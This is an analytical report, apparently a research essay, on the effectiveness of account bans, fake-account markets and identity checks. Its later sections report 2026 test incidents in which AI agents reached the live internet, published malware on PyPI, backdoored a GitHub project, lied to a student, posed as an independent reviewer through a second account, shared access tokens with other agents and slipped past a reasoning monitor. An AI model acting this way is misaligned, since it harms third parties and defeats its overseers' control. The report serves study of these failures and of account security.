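The affected users stayed on Reddit, and the most active of them wrote about 10% more comments in the remaining forums than they otherwise would have. Activity was therefore displaced, but affected users' comments outside the banned forums contained about 20% fewer slurs. The decline remained when the researchers compared people within the same discussions, so users moving to politer forums doesn't fully explain it. The researchers also found no evidence that users had recreated the banned forums elsewhere on Reddit.

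However, the use of slurs fell about as much among people who had rarely commented in the banned forums as among those who had spent most of their time there. If losing the forum changed people's behaviour, we would expect the heavy users to change more. Di Lizia and Shevchenko suggest that whether people were exposed to a banned forum matters more than how much they were exposed. Alternatively, the new rule may have made people more careful by giving them reason to fear for their own accounts.

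Either way, the result doesn't carry over easily to account bans. A replacement forum is useful only if many people move to it together, but a banned user can open a new account alone. Unlike banned users, Reddit's users also still had accounts to lose, so they had a reason to obey the new rule.

An earlier study of Reddit had a different result for departures. ITPro's *Reddit's ban on hate groups leads to far less abuse* describes research led by the Georgia Institute of Technology on the closure of a racist forum and a forum that mocked fat people. Users of these forums left Reddit at significantly higher rates than average, and those who stayed often used much less hate speech. Both results look like success for Reddit, but some of those who left may have continued on another site, which wouldn't show up in a study of Reddit's comments.

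A Facebook study by Thomas and Wahedi (2023), summarised by Di Lizia and Shevchenko, bears more directly on account bans because Facebook removed the leaders of hate organisations and not just their forums. Facebook removed them at different times, so the researchers could compare audiences whose leaders had been removed with audiences whose leaders were still there. After a removal, the audience saw and wrote less hateful content. This is good evidence that banning a few important accounts can weaken a network, at least on the platform that bans them.

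The evidence from other platforms is less favourable. Di Lizia and Shevchenko also cite Rizzi (2024), who found that Twitter's 2020 moderation policy reduced racist hate speech there but may have increased harm on alternative platforms. Niverthi and colleagues describe research by Ali and colleagues (2021), which found that people who opened accounts on the social network Gab after Twitter banned them for toxic behaviour became more active but lost their audience. That is a large loss for someone who wants to persuade strangers, but a much smaller one for someone who mainly wants to plan violence with people who already agree.

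## Prices and test purchases in the market for fake accounts

A banned operator can buy fake accounts in bulk, or buy the phone verification that a new account requires. Prices are evidence of how well the checks on new accounts work, because sellers have to spend more to pass a harder check and will charge more as a result. Bans should affect prices too. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga, argued in 2019 that sellers pass the cost of replacing removed accounts on to customers, according to Euromaidan Press' *NATO CoE's experiment*.

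A low price is stronger evidence than a high one about whether checks make banned accounts expensive to replace. An operator who can buy a working account for 50 cents need not pay more to replace a banned one, so the checks can't have made replacement expensive. A high price can have other causes, such as a surge in demand or expensive phone contracts in a particular country.

### The Cambridge index

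Sellers of SMS verifications control many phone numbers. They receive a platform's code on one and pass it to the customer. In *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025) say that nobody had studied this market systematically before. They built the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI), which records daily verification prices for more than 500 platforms and 197 countries.

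According to COTSI's *Methodology*, the researchers found 17 sellers and considered the ten with the most web traffic. To enter the index, a seller had to make its price and stock data freely available and offer verifications about as good as its competitors'. The methodology page gives the number of sellers in the index as five, but the University of Cambridge's announcement of the results, *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, gives it as four at any one time. The index weights its averages by stock, so an offer of 100,000 verifications counts a hundred times as much as an offer of 1,000.

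The table shows the average price of one verification in the year to July 2025.

| Country | Average price | Platform | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | Amazon | $0.12 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 |
| Russia | $0.08 | X, Instagram | $0.10 |
| | | Facebook, Grindr, Shopify | $0.08 |

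The university's announcement gives the 8-cent price for "Meta", which must mean Facebook because Instagram, also owned by Meta, has its own price. The Star's *How much does an army of bots cost* (2025) gives the price for Facebook.

The averages combine prices that differ widely between platforms. The American average was 26 cents, but The Jerusalem Post found on the researchers' dashboard that an American number cost about $3 for use on WhatsApp and 8 cents for use on X.

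The index also covers companies whose services an AI agent might need, including Amazon Web Services and OpenAI. A listing proves that somebody offers codes for these companies, but not that the resulting accounts work. OpenAI also asks for identity documents for some of its models.

### Why WhatsApp costs ten times as much as X

Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, told reporters that fake accounts on messaging apps may be expensive because the apps vet new users more strictly, and he called X "quite lax". WhatsApp says it screens users by technical and behavioural signals as well as phone numbers. If vetting explains the difference in price, then the price of a fake account measures how strong a platform's checks are.

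But demand could also explain it. WhatsApp and Telegram users can see each other's phone numbers, so an operator who wants to pass as a local needs a local number. Facebook users can't see where an account's number comes from, so an account registered in Russia can comment on an American election without arousing suspicion.

The researchers examined prices in the 30 days before 61 national elections. The price of a verification in the country holding the election rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, while prices for Facebook and Instagram showed no link with elections. Extra demand for local numbers seems a more likely cause than both messaging apps tightening their checks before elections, so prices can evidently rise without checks becoming stricter. Still, a 15% rise is small compared with a tenfold price difference, so stricter vetting may well explain part of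 that gap.

The Cambridge team attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to photo identification rules. Those rules protect a platform only if it requires a local number. If it accepts numbers from any country, the operator's cost of replacing an account depends on the price in the cheapest country.

### What a working account costs

The Cambridge researchers also tested sellers' services by trying to verify American Facebook accounts. 21% of attempts succeeded with one big seller and over 90% with another. The researchers attribute much of the difference to virtual phone numbers, which telecoms companies supply cheaply and in bulk for business use, and which many platforms now reject.

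They don't report what they paid. If buyers also pay for codes that fail, a working account costs the price of a code divided by the success rate, as in the turnover model.

| Price of one verification | 21% succeed | 90% succeed |
|---|---|---|
| $0.08 (Facebook, all countries) | $0.38 | $0.09 |
| $0.26 (United States, all platforms) | $1.24 | $0.29 |

An American Facebook account probably costs between the two rows' figures, since the American average includes much more expensive platforms and the Facebook average includes cheaper countries.

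On these figures, a seller whose codes usually work could charge over four times as much as the other seller and still be the better buy. The index misses this because it counts a code that usually fails the same as one that usually works. Its weighting may make the problem worse, because if buyers avoid unreliable numbers, those numbers stay in stock and lower the average.

A verification is also only part of what an account requires. The operator needs an email address and a network address, and some platforms block the network address when a registration fails. Someone has to register the account by hand or write software to do it. An account meant to look established has to sit unused for months, and the platform may ban it at any point.

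Older prices give some idea of how much this adds. In *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, Thomas, McCoy and colleagues (2013) found sellers charging 10 to 15 cents each for bulk phone verifications and 45 cents to $1.50 for a finished Facebook account with a verified phone. The finished account cost three to 15 times as much as the verification. If that ratio still held, a Facebook account would cost 24 cents to $1.20 when a verification costs 8 cents. However, the researchers had no permission to buy Facebook accounts, and they warned that some offers might be scams.

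The cheapest phone-verified Google accounts, however, sold for 8.5 cents, less than the 14 cents charged for a single verification code. Maleki and colleagues note that this is possible only if sellers used the same number for several accounts or found a cheaper source. Using the Cambridge prices for the United States and Britain, and SIM card prices still from 2013–2014, their model puts the overstatement from ignoring shared numbers at a factor of 1.18 to 4.32.

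Sellers can also use one SIM card on hundreds of platforms. Anton Dek, who led the Cambridge study with Roozenbeek, says that sellers recoup the cost of the card on popular apps such as Facebook and Telegram and then profit from the rest. A price of a few cents at a minor service may therefore leave out the cost of the card, because sales for the popular apps have already covered it.

A price index leaves out phone numbers that are free. *Your Code is 0000* (2023) examined free disposable phone numbers and found that people mostly used them to get around phone checks. Messages connected with creating fake accounts had grown from thousands a year in 2018 to millions. Google, Facebook, banks and governments were sending codes to these numbers, and the study found no effective protection against their use to get around checks.

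### Buying Twitter accounts

Collecting prices for finished accounts takes more effort, because somebody has to buy the accounts to find out whether the offers are real. With Twitter's permission, Thomas and colleagues bought 121,027 Twitter accounts from 27 sellers between June 2012 and April 2013. The accounts cost between 1 and 20 cents each, with a median of 4 cents. Sellers filled 70% of the orders within a day, and individual sellers hardly changed their prices over the ten months.

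The accounts with a confirmed email address cost 4.7 cents on average, compared with 3 cents for those without. This suggests that email confirmation raised the price by 56%, or less than 2 cents.

When Twitter demanded a CAPTCHA, 92% of the sellers' attempts to register failed. At that rate, a seller needs about 12 attempts for each account. But paying a person to solve a CAPTCHA cost only 0.07 cents at around that time, so 12 attempts would have added less than a cent to the cost of each account. Blocking nearly every attempt can therefore have little effect on the price of accounts if retrying is almost free.

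Sellers also had little reason to fear losing their stock. They typically held an account for a month before selling it, and some advertised the age of their accounts. Twitter eventually suspended only 8% of the accounts that the researchers bought and left unused.

The researchers then helped Twitter carry out the sweep described earlier. They had found patterns in how each seller's software chose names and filled in the registration form, and used them to identify several million accounts registered over the previous year. The sweep caught an estimated 95% of the sellers' accounts.

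The suspensions also seem to have affected very few real users. Only 0.08% of the suspended accounts appealed, and Twitter judged 93% of those appeals fraudulent. Some real users may have left without appealing, but the appeal rate was less than a fortieth of Anthropic's in early 2026. This strengthens the suspicion that Anthropic's bans affected many ordinary people, though the two services and their appeal procedures differ.

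Of the accounts the researchers bought right after the sweep, 90% were dead. Two weeks later they bought another 6,879, and 54% of those were dead. At the median price of 4 cents, and without replacements from the seller, the cost of a working account would have fallen from 40 cents to about 9 cents.

The sellers' listed prices never rose appreciably, but the cost of a working account increased tenfold, and most of that increase was gone within two weeks. The Cambridge index tracks only listed prices, so it would not have shown the increase.

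Buyers might have been able to afford even 40 cents an account. The researchers estimate that the 27 sellers together earned between $127,000 and $459,000 a year from Twitter accounts, while sending spam or selling fake antivirus software could bring in tens of millions. In a typical month, those sellers registered 10–20% of all accounts Twitter later flagged as spam.

### When Google restricted phone numbers

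Prices responded when Google made new accounts harder to produce. For *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*, Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues tracked the advertised prices of 14 sellers and bought 2,217 phone-verified Google accounts from seven of them, paying between $85 and $500 per 1,000. Every account worked on delivery, but Google disabled 68% of them within a month.

These figures can replace the invented ones in the turnover model. If the risk of a ban was the same every day, the accounts lasted 26 days on average. To keep 1,000 accounts running, an operator would have had to buy 38 new ones a day, at a total daily cost of $3 to $19. The actual cost may have been higher, since Google presumably bans an account sooner when its owner uses it for spam.

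During the study, the price of the cheaper accounts fell by 30–40%, while the price of those that cost more than $150 per 1,000 stayed the same. Sellers had found a large supply of free internet phone numbers, so they no longer had to pay for numbers to pass phone verification. At the peak, these free numbers were used to verify 60–80% of the phone-verified accounts that Google disabled.

In January 2014 Google blocked some of the numbers and limited others to one account each. Prices, which had fallen by 30–40%, then returned to their earlier level, a rise of 43–67%. If accounts cost 8.5 cents at the lowest point, Google's action added about 4 to 6 cents to the price of each.

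The timing suggests that free phone numbers caused the fall and Google's restrictions caused the recovery. The abstract of *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* reports only a correlation, and it mentions a supply of short-lived numbers from India and Indonesia as another possible cause of the fall.

The researchers bought a further 2,478 accounts in April. The share using numbers from one internet phone company had fallen to 12%, from 80% before the restrictions. Some sellers had moved to companies the researchers hadn't seen before. Google had made accounts a few cents more expensive but had not stopped the trade.

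Google's action probably affected prices differently from Twitter's sweep because its restrictions made new accounts more expensive to create. Sellers raised their prices to match. Twitter destroyed accounts that sellers had already made, but replacing them cost as little as before.

### Renting fake accounts

An operator who wants attention for a post doesn't need to own any accounts, because sellers will have their own fake accounts like it or comment on it. NATO StratCom COE regularly buys such engagement for posts it has made for the purpose, then checks how many of the accounts survive. Its latest report is *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (2026).

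According to PPC Land's *Cheap bots overwhelm platforms despite years of detection promises*, the centre paid about €252 between September and November 2025 for more than 100,000 likes, comments and other interactions from over 30,000 fake accounts on seven platforms, including Facebook, TikTok, X and YouTube. Four weeks after the purchase, most of the accounts were still active on most of the platforms. The Russian network VKontakte did best, removing 96% of the accounts the researchers had identified.

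The centre paid less than one euro cent for each account that took part. Even if verifying an account cost only 8 US cents, a seller would have to use it for about eight orders like this to recover that cost. The business therefore depends on reusing accounts across customers, and at these prices it would be unprofitable if a platform banned accounts after their first order. Removing 96% of accounts within four weeks may not be fast enough, because an account could serve many customers in its first few days.

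The centre paid about 0.56 cents per interaction in 2019, when it bought 54,000 for €300, and about 0.25 cents in 2025. This drop is weak evidence that bans have become less effective, because the price depends so much on what the centre ordered. On figures from its 2022 experiment, €10 bought either 90,000 views or 200 comments. There is also little evidence that better defences have raised prices. In an earlier study, NATO StratCom COE reported that prices had risen after platforms promised to protect themselves better, but it called the evidence anecdotal.

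### Raids and new laws

Governments have begun to act against SIM farms, the collections of SIM cards that sellers use to receive verification codes. In April 2025 Britain became the first country in Europe to pass a law against them. In October 2025 Europol, the European Union's police agency, took action against a SIM-farm service. Russia has banned people from registering accounts on behalf of others, and by September 2025 sellers had stopped offering Russian numbers.

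Each of these measures could serve as a natural experiment. If British prices rose after the ban while prices in similar countries stayed the same, the ban would be the likely reason. But the averages the Cambridge team published can't show the effect of any of the three, because they cover prices only up to 27 July 2025. Europol's action and the withdrawal of Russian numbers came later, and the British law had not taken effect when the team announced its results that December. The British average of 10 cents is useful mainly as a baseline.

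Russia's rule led sellers to withdraw Russian numbers altogether. This matters a great deal to anyone who needs a Russian number on WhatsApp or Telegram, but very little to someone who can use a number from any country. At average prices for the preceding year, a British number would have cost 2 cents more per verification than a Russian one. Sellers based in Russia have also continued to offer numbers from other countries.

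The Twitter and Google cases suggest how the effects of raids and laws might appear in later data. A raid destroys stock, as Twitter's sweep did, so the number of verifications on sale should fall at once and may recover within weeks. A law that makes every new phone number more expensive should raise prices for as long as the police enforce it. The Cambridge index records stock and price daily, so it could detect either effect. It would not show a fall in the share of codes that work, which only regular test purchases could reveal.

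## Tests and incidents in which AI agents registered accounts

In 2026, AI agents in cybersecurity tests tried to open accounts at real services, although nobody had asked them to. They had no money, phone or identity documents.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a simulated company network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. In the cases below, the agents got onto the open internet, where they had to pass the same checks as other applicants. An exercise that stays inside its simulation is poor evidence about account checks, because a simulated sign-up page can require a phone number but can't compare the applicant with millions of earlier ones or close the account a day later, and its designer decides in advance how strict it is.

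### An account at PyPI

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes an agent running on Claude Mythos 5, a model Anthropic offers only to selected organisations. According to its prompt, the agent had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

The agent found setup instructions for employees of the fictional target company, which included installing a Python package that did not exist. The agent decided to publish malicious code under that package's name and wait for the company's computers to install it. It needed an account at PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software, to do this.

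The agent needed an email address to register at PyPI, and it needed a phone number to get one. It looked for a free number but didn't find one it could use. It then tried several ways of getting money to pay for a number, including a search for cryptocurrency, and all of them failed. It went back to looking for email providers and found a free one whose domain PyPI had not blocked. It used an address from that provider to open a PyPI account and publish the package.

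In September Anthropic published a longer analysis with a timeline of the agent's 1,881 actions.

| Actions | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| 30 | Reached the real internet |
| 60–69 | Decided to publish a malicious package |
| 85–300 | Tried many email providers |
| 300–560 | Looked for a phone number and briefly for money |
| 1,395–1,450 | Published the package, which real machines installed |
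| 1,456–1,560 | Collected login details and used them against a real company |
| 1,685–1,881 | Worked on a second malicious package |

The agent took about 1,300 actions, or 70% of the session, between its first attempts to get an email address and the publication of the package. Anthropic says the runs in its incidents each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. If the actions took about equally long, this part of the session lasted about 7 to 24 hours. The checks caused at most that much delay, since the agent also had to write the package.

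A replacement account would probably have taken much less time, because the agent now knew an email provider that worked. The 1,300 actions are therefore a poor estimate of D, the replacement time in the turnover model. Another agent would have to find a provider itself, unless somebody left it notes.

### What stopped the agent and what did not

The agent couldn't register with the email providers it tried first because they required a phone number. *Your Code is 0000* found in 2023 that free disposable numbers were widely used to get around such checks, so it is a little surprising that the agent couldn't find one that worked. The email providers may have started rejecting these numbers since then, but one agent's failure doesn't prove that.

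A phone verification often costs only a few cents, but the agent had no way to pay. The lack of any means of payment was therefore more of an obstacle than the phone check itself. A person with a bank card, or an agent whose user had given it one, could have passed in minutes.

The agent registered an account on PyPI even though the registration page had bot protection, which the agent remarked on. PyPI also blocked certain email domains, but not the one the agent eventually found.

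A simple formula shows why the other email providers' strictness didn't help PyPI. Suppose PyPI accepts addresses from n providers, and getting an address from provider i costs the agent eᵢ in money and effort. If passing PyPI's own checks costs k, the whole account costs

c = k + min(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

The value of c depends only on the cheapest provider. If 99 out of 100 providers start to require a phone number, c stays the same as long as the hundredth doesn't.

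Blocking bad providers one by one has a related weakness. Suppose each provider is closed to the agent with probability b, either because it wants a phone number or because PyPI rejects its addresses. If the providers are independent of each other, the chance that at least one remains open is

1 − bⁿ

If each of 100 providers independently blocks the agent with probability b = 0.95, the chance that at least one is open is 99.4%. The agent would need to try about 20 providers on average to find an open one. Many people would give up sooner, but an agent can keep trying for as long as its session runs.

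PyPI could instead accept email addresses only from providers that require a phone number, so every account would need at least one phone verification. But this would shut out programmers who use a small provider or their own domain, and it would do little to stop an operator who can pay for verifications.

PyPI's security systems automatically removed the package within about an hour of publication, by which time 15 systems had installed it. Anthropic now believes that all 15 belonged to security vendors, which install new packages in isolated environments to inspect them. One vendor's scanner leaked its login details to the agent, which used them to get into the vendor's live database. The removal came too late to prevent this break-in, though it may well have been fast enough to protect ordinary programmers. The agent continued after the removal and was preparing another malicious package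 when the session timed out.

The run did not test whether a demand for identity documents would have stopped the agent. In a separate experiment, Anthropic's researchers replayed the transcript up to action 81, shortly before the agent searched for an email address, and asked the model why it was going ahead. It answered that registering a throwaway account was not itself harmful and that it would abort if it met identity verification that looked genuine. This is weak evidence that such a demand would have worked, because demands for a phone number in the real run only made the agent look for one, and Anthropic found that the model's answers to such questions often contradicted each other.

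### Fake identities on GitHub

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, also had an incident in late July 2026. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access to measure what they could do under the conditions a human attacker would have. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

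In the most serious run, a Mythos 5 agent searched the internet for anything connected with the exercise and mistook a real open-source project on GitHub, the code-sharing site, for part of the test. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the name of a repository (a project's folder of code) happened to match a keyword from the exercise. The agent then hid malware in a pull request, a proposed change to the project's code. The project's maintainer would have to accept the change before it could do any damage.

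The agent needed a GitHub account to submit the pull request. A CAPTCHA stopped one attempt to register, but none appeared on a later attempt.

Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, noticed the malware and posted a warning. The agent denied the accusation and replaced the incriminating code. It also posted from a second account, posing as a user of the software who had checked the code and found nothing wrong. Willison (2026), a blogger who reproduced parts of AISI's technical report, quotes a summary of the agent's reasoning. The agent planned to post the comment a few minutes after its own denial "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". It then used the first account to thank the second for verifying the code.

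According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, Demir began to doubt his conclusion after reading the replies from both accounts. He ran the code in an isolated environment, confirmed that it was malicious and stood by his warning. The maintainer closed the pull request. Demir told Reuters, in an interview carried by NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*, that he had thought his opponent was human "because it was clearly lying to me".

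The second account was a sockpuppet, not ban evasion, because the first account was still open. But AISI reports that after the public challenge, the agent also considered adopting a new identity to continue. People who open new accounts after a ban reason the same way. AISI's report doesn't describe any agent replacing a suspended account with a new one, so it is unknown how well this agent would have done so.

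GitHub did place one useful restriction on the new account. When someone contributes to a project for the first time, GitHub can hold back the automated checks on their code until a maintainer approves them. According to The Hacker News, the checks on the agent's pull request stayed in the queue unapproved. This is an example of what Friedman and Resnick call paying one's dues, since a newcomer may propose a change but can't make the project's machines run it. An agent could get around this limit by first making honest contributions, which would take time but no money.

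### Suspension, appeal and sharing

A different Mythos 5 agent put the same malicious installer into 145 repositories, and GitHub suspended its account. SC Media reports that the agent then appealed. GitHub must therefore have suspended the account while the agent was still running, and presumably before AISI told the company about the incident.

GitHub also suspended the fake personas from the dispute with Demir, but it is unclear whether it identified them on its own. Before publishing its report, AISI had told GitHub about the agents' activity and worked with it to remove what they left behind. If GitHub acted only on this information, the contrast with the other account would be unsurprising. Software can easily spot an account that puts the same file in 145 repositories. An account that submits one pull request and argues about it looks much like an ordinary programmer, and in this case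 a student stopped the pull request by reading the code.

Filing an appeal takes an agent almost no effort. If agents routinely appeal, a high rate of appeals becomes weaker evidence that a service has banned ordinary people. Services would also have to spend more time on appeals or make them harder to file, which would hurt the people they banned by mistake.

This agent had some reason to want its old account back, because other agents were using it. It had published an access token for the account, and agents in three other runs found and used the token. Reports differ on whether the agent meant to share the token from the start. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* says it did, while The Hacker News says the agent was using GitHub to control its malware. When the agent learned of the others, it didn't cancel the token but left them a file with instructions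 on how to behave.

One registration thus served four agents, so the cost per agent was a quarter of the cost of an account. But sharing also makes a ban more effective, because a single suspension takes the account away from all four, and the service doesn't first have to link four separate accounts.

One of the agents that used the token was running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and it could have kept using the account even if Anthropic had cut off the agent that opened it. An AI provider that bans a user may therefore leave behind accounts on other services that somebody else's agent can take over, and the provider may not know about them.

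The instructions can also reduce the time it takes to replace an account. An agent that has spent hours finding out which services will accept it can write down what it learned, so later agents don't have to repeat the search. Human operators have long shared or sold such knowledge. AISI's agents shared theirs within a few days, without a human arranging it.

### CAPTCHAs

The same GPT-5.6 Sol run is the clearest example of an agent passing CAPTCHAs at real services. According to iTnews, the agent registered accounts with six network service providers and passed four CAPTCHAs in the process. We can't calculate a success rate without knowing how often it failed, but the run shows that CAPTCHAs don't reliably separate people from current agents.

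The Mythos 5 agent's experience at GitHub illustrates another problem. GitHub evidently doesn't show a CAPTCHA on every registration attempt, which spares honest users some trouble. Suppose a service challenges a share h of the agent's attempts, and the agent solves a share s of the challenges it gets. If nothing else stops it, the share of attempts that succeed is

p = (1 − h) + hs

If the service challenges 90% of attempts and the agent can't solve any CAPTCHAs, p is 10%, so the agent needs ten attempts per account on average. If the agent learns to solve half of the challenges, p rises to 55% and it needs fewer than two. Harder puzzles can't push p below 10%, because the service lets 10% of attempts through unchallenged.

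Whether ten attempts are a serious obstacle depends on what each one costs. For the sellers of Twitter accounts, retrying was almost free. An agent's operator pays for computing time rather than a worker's wages. At a hypothetical five cents per attempt, ten attempts would cost 50 cents, which would make accounts too expensive for a spammer who needs a million of them but would hardly affect an agent that needs one.

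### Agents that used other people's access

In most of the other incidents of 2026, agents gained access to systems without registering an account. Anthropic has disclosed four incidents from its own evaluations, and only the PyPI case depended on a new account. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target and extracted login details and several hundred rows of data. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets, found a company whose application exposed its credentials, and broke in.

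The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, seems to have been similar. Agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into its systems. In its summary of what the models did, OpenAI says they communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited vulnerabilities in shared infrastructure, gained internet access and entered third-party systems, but does not mention them registering accounts. The Hacker News describes another incident in which an OpenAI model found a real website's credentials and used them to operate the site.

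The Mythos 5 agent in the PyPI case registered an account and used stolen credentials in the same session. It took about 1,300 actions to get an account and publish the package, and about 100 to collect and use the leaked credentials. The two counts aren't fully comparable, because the agent obtained the credentials through the package. Even so, stealing access may sometimes be quicker than signing up for an agent with these skills.

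### How often would this happen?

These incidents show that agents can get accounts at some real services, but they are much weaker evidence of how often agents would try. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35 (3%). The Hacker News warns that AISI didn't present these results as a comparison between the models and hasn't established that it tested them under matching conditions.

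The runs were also not independent. In three of the ten runs with unsanctioned actions, agents used the token that another agent had left in public, and perhaps some of them would have stayed within the test if they hadn't found it. Some agents had also received the wrong prompt, which made the task look impossible by permitted means. AISI thinks this pushed them towards more drastic methods, but says that agents with the right prompt also took unsanctioned actions in other runs.

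Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic restarted the GitHub run from a particular point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models. The 83% applies only to runs that have already reached that point. Of the 43 runs that started from the beginning, AISI describes only one that led to the pull request and the fake reviewer.

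Anthropic's search for incidents doesn't give a rate either. The company scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and found no further case of similar or worse severity. An agent that opened an email account and did nothing harmful with it might not have been severe enough to count.

All of these agents ran without the filters that normally block cyberattacks. Anthropic later tested its filters on the transcripts and says that the ones on Claude Fable 5, one of its publicly released models, would have blocked the three incidents it first disclosed. Some other safeguards did less well. For example, a monitor that reads the model's reasoning would have missed the PyPI case, because it concluded from that reasoning that the whole environment was simulated.

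For most agents in public use, then, the provider would probably step in before any PyPI or GitHub check mattered. But these filters are designed to detect cyberattacks. They would be less likely to flag an agent that opens twenty accounts to praise a restaurant, since registering an account is a normal task for an agent.

### Did the agents think it was real?

The agents may have behaved this way only because they thought they were in an exercise. Anthropic leaned towards this explanation in July, when it called its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model, but it retracted much of that assessment in September.

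During the PyPI run, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic then showed separate copies of the model the same pieces of evidence one at a time, without the history of the run. These copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. In the run itself, the model clearly labelled what it saw as real only three times, in about 1% of its actions. So the model could recognise the real internet, but the plan it was pursuing seems to have biased how it read the evidence.

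The researchers also replayed the run from just before the model committed to its plan, adding hints that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead about as often as before, in roughly 45% of replays. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was live on the public internet changed what the model did. It then never published the package by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

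In October, AISI published a follow-up on the GitHub case that examined why Mythos 5 had attacked the project and created the fake accounts (AISI 2026). According to The Indian Express article *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the researchers edited the progress summary the model was working from so that it described the target as a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked as often as before. It often agreed that the attack would be harmful and then carried it out.

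The two results may differ because of where the information appeared. Anthropic put its statement in the latest output the model saw, while AISI put its own in a summary of everything so far. Another Anthropic experiment, which inserted a reminder to deal only with the systems named in the task, suggests that placement matters. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since. But the two teams were also studying different attacks, so placement may not be the whole explanation.

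What the agents believed hardly matters for judging the checks, because the email providers were real, including the one that didn't require a phone number. GitHub would also have given an account to an equally skilled agent that knew it was not in an exercise. Such an agent might even have done better, because an agent that thinks it is in an exercise has less reason to avoid attention. One agent, for example, carelessly filled 145 repositories with the same file.

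The agents' beliefs matter more for whether they would try at all, and the newest models seem somewhat better in this respect. In Anthropic's simulated version of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models acted only after saying, correctly, that they were in a simulation, so it is hard to know what they would do on the real internet.

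The reminder experiment may also be relevant to the warnings that platforms give before a ban. A person may remember a warning for weeks, but an agent like Mythos 5 might comply at once and then drift back to its plan within a few steps, unless the service repeated the warning each time the agent acted. The reminder in the experiment was also a message from the user. A notice on a website would probably influence the model less, because developers train their models not to follow instructions on web pages.

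## Comparisons of weak and strong identity checks

The email providers that turned away the Mythos 5 agent asked only for a phone number, and an agent with a few cents to spend might have rented one. Other checks require things harder to buy, such as a passport that matches the applicant's face.

### What each check ties an account to

| Check | What it ties the account to | What an agent without a legal identity lacks |
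|---|---|---|
| Code sent to a phone | A number that can receive a message | A phone contract, though it may be able to rent a number |
| Payment card | A customer of a bank or card company | A bank account in its own name |
| Identity document with a live face check | A documented person who was present once | A document and a face |
| Company verification | A registered company, and often a person acting for it | The legal standing to own or represent a company |
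| Personhood credential | One distinct person, whose name stays hidden | A body to present to the issuer |

Stronger checks cost platforms more. One practitioner told Gurley and Allen that a text message costs about half a US cent, and one said an identity check costs about a dollar, about 200 times as much.

A payment card is a weaker check than it looks, because many platforms accept payment methods that a customer can use once and discard. Company verification is also fallible. A platform can compare a business's registration number with official records, but a fraudster can set up a real company in one of the countries that register businesses with few questions. The platform may also struggle to tell whether an applicant has authority to act for the company.

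For a ban to last, the service also has to notice when a banned person applies again. OpenAI does this by limiting each person to one verification. According to Gurley and Allen's interviewees, advertising platforms look for repeat offenders mainly through signals such as devices and network addresses. A service that checks passports but never compares them with those of people it has banned can give the police a name, but the same person can register again.

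If a service allows only one account per person, an operator needs a new person for every replacement account. In the turnover model, keeping N accounts that each last L days requires N/L new people a day. An operator with 1,000 accounts that last 30 days would need about 33 new people a day, or about 12,000 a year. An agent with a single hosting account would need about 12 people a year, or only one if the account lasted the whole year. Strong checks therefore limit large operations much more than they limit an agent that needs one account.

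### Document rules for SIM cards

Japan's high verification prices in the Cambridge index may reflect its document rules, but SIM cards are also expensive there. Russia also requires identification, yet verifications were cheaper there than in Britain, where people can buy SIM cards without identifying themselves. Strict enforcement probably matters as much as having a rule. A better test would compare prices in one country before and after it introduced a document rule.

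### Advertisers on Facebook and Instagram

Meta has had to verify every advertiser in a few places, including Taiwan and Singapore, and it measured the effect. Reuters described internal documents containing the results in an article carried by Carrier Management (2025).

Elsewhere, a customer could buy most advertisements with an ordinary user account. Opening one required an email address or phone number, plus a name and birthdate that Meta did not necessarily check. A banned fraudster could sign up again. According to an internal analysis from 2022, seven in ten newly active advertisers were promoting scams, illicit goods or poor-quality products on Meta's platforms.

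In Meta's tests, verification immediately reduced scam advertisements by up to 29% in the places that required it. Taiwan's government reports larger falls over about a year, of 96% for investment scams and 94% for impersonation. However, the government was also scanning advertisements with its own AI system, running a portal where citizens could report fraud, and threatening to fine Meta $180,000 for each unverified scam advertisement.

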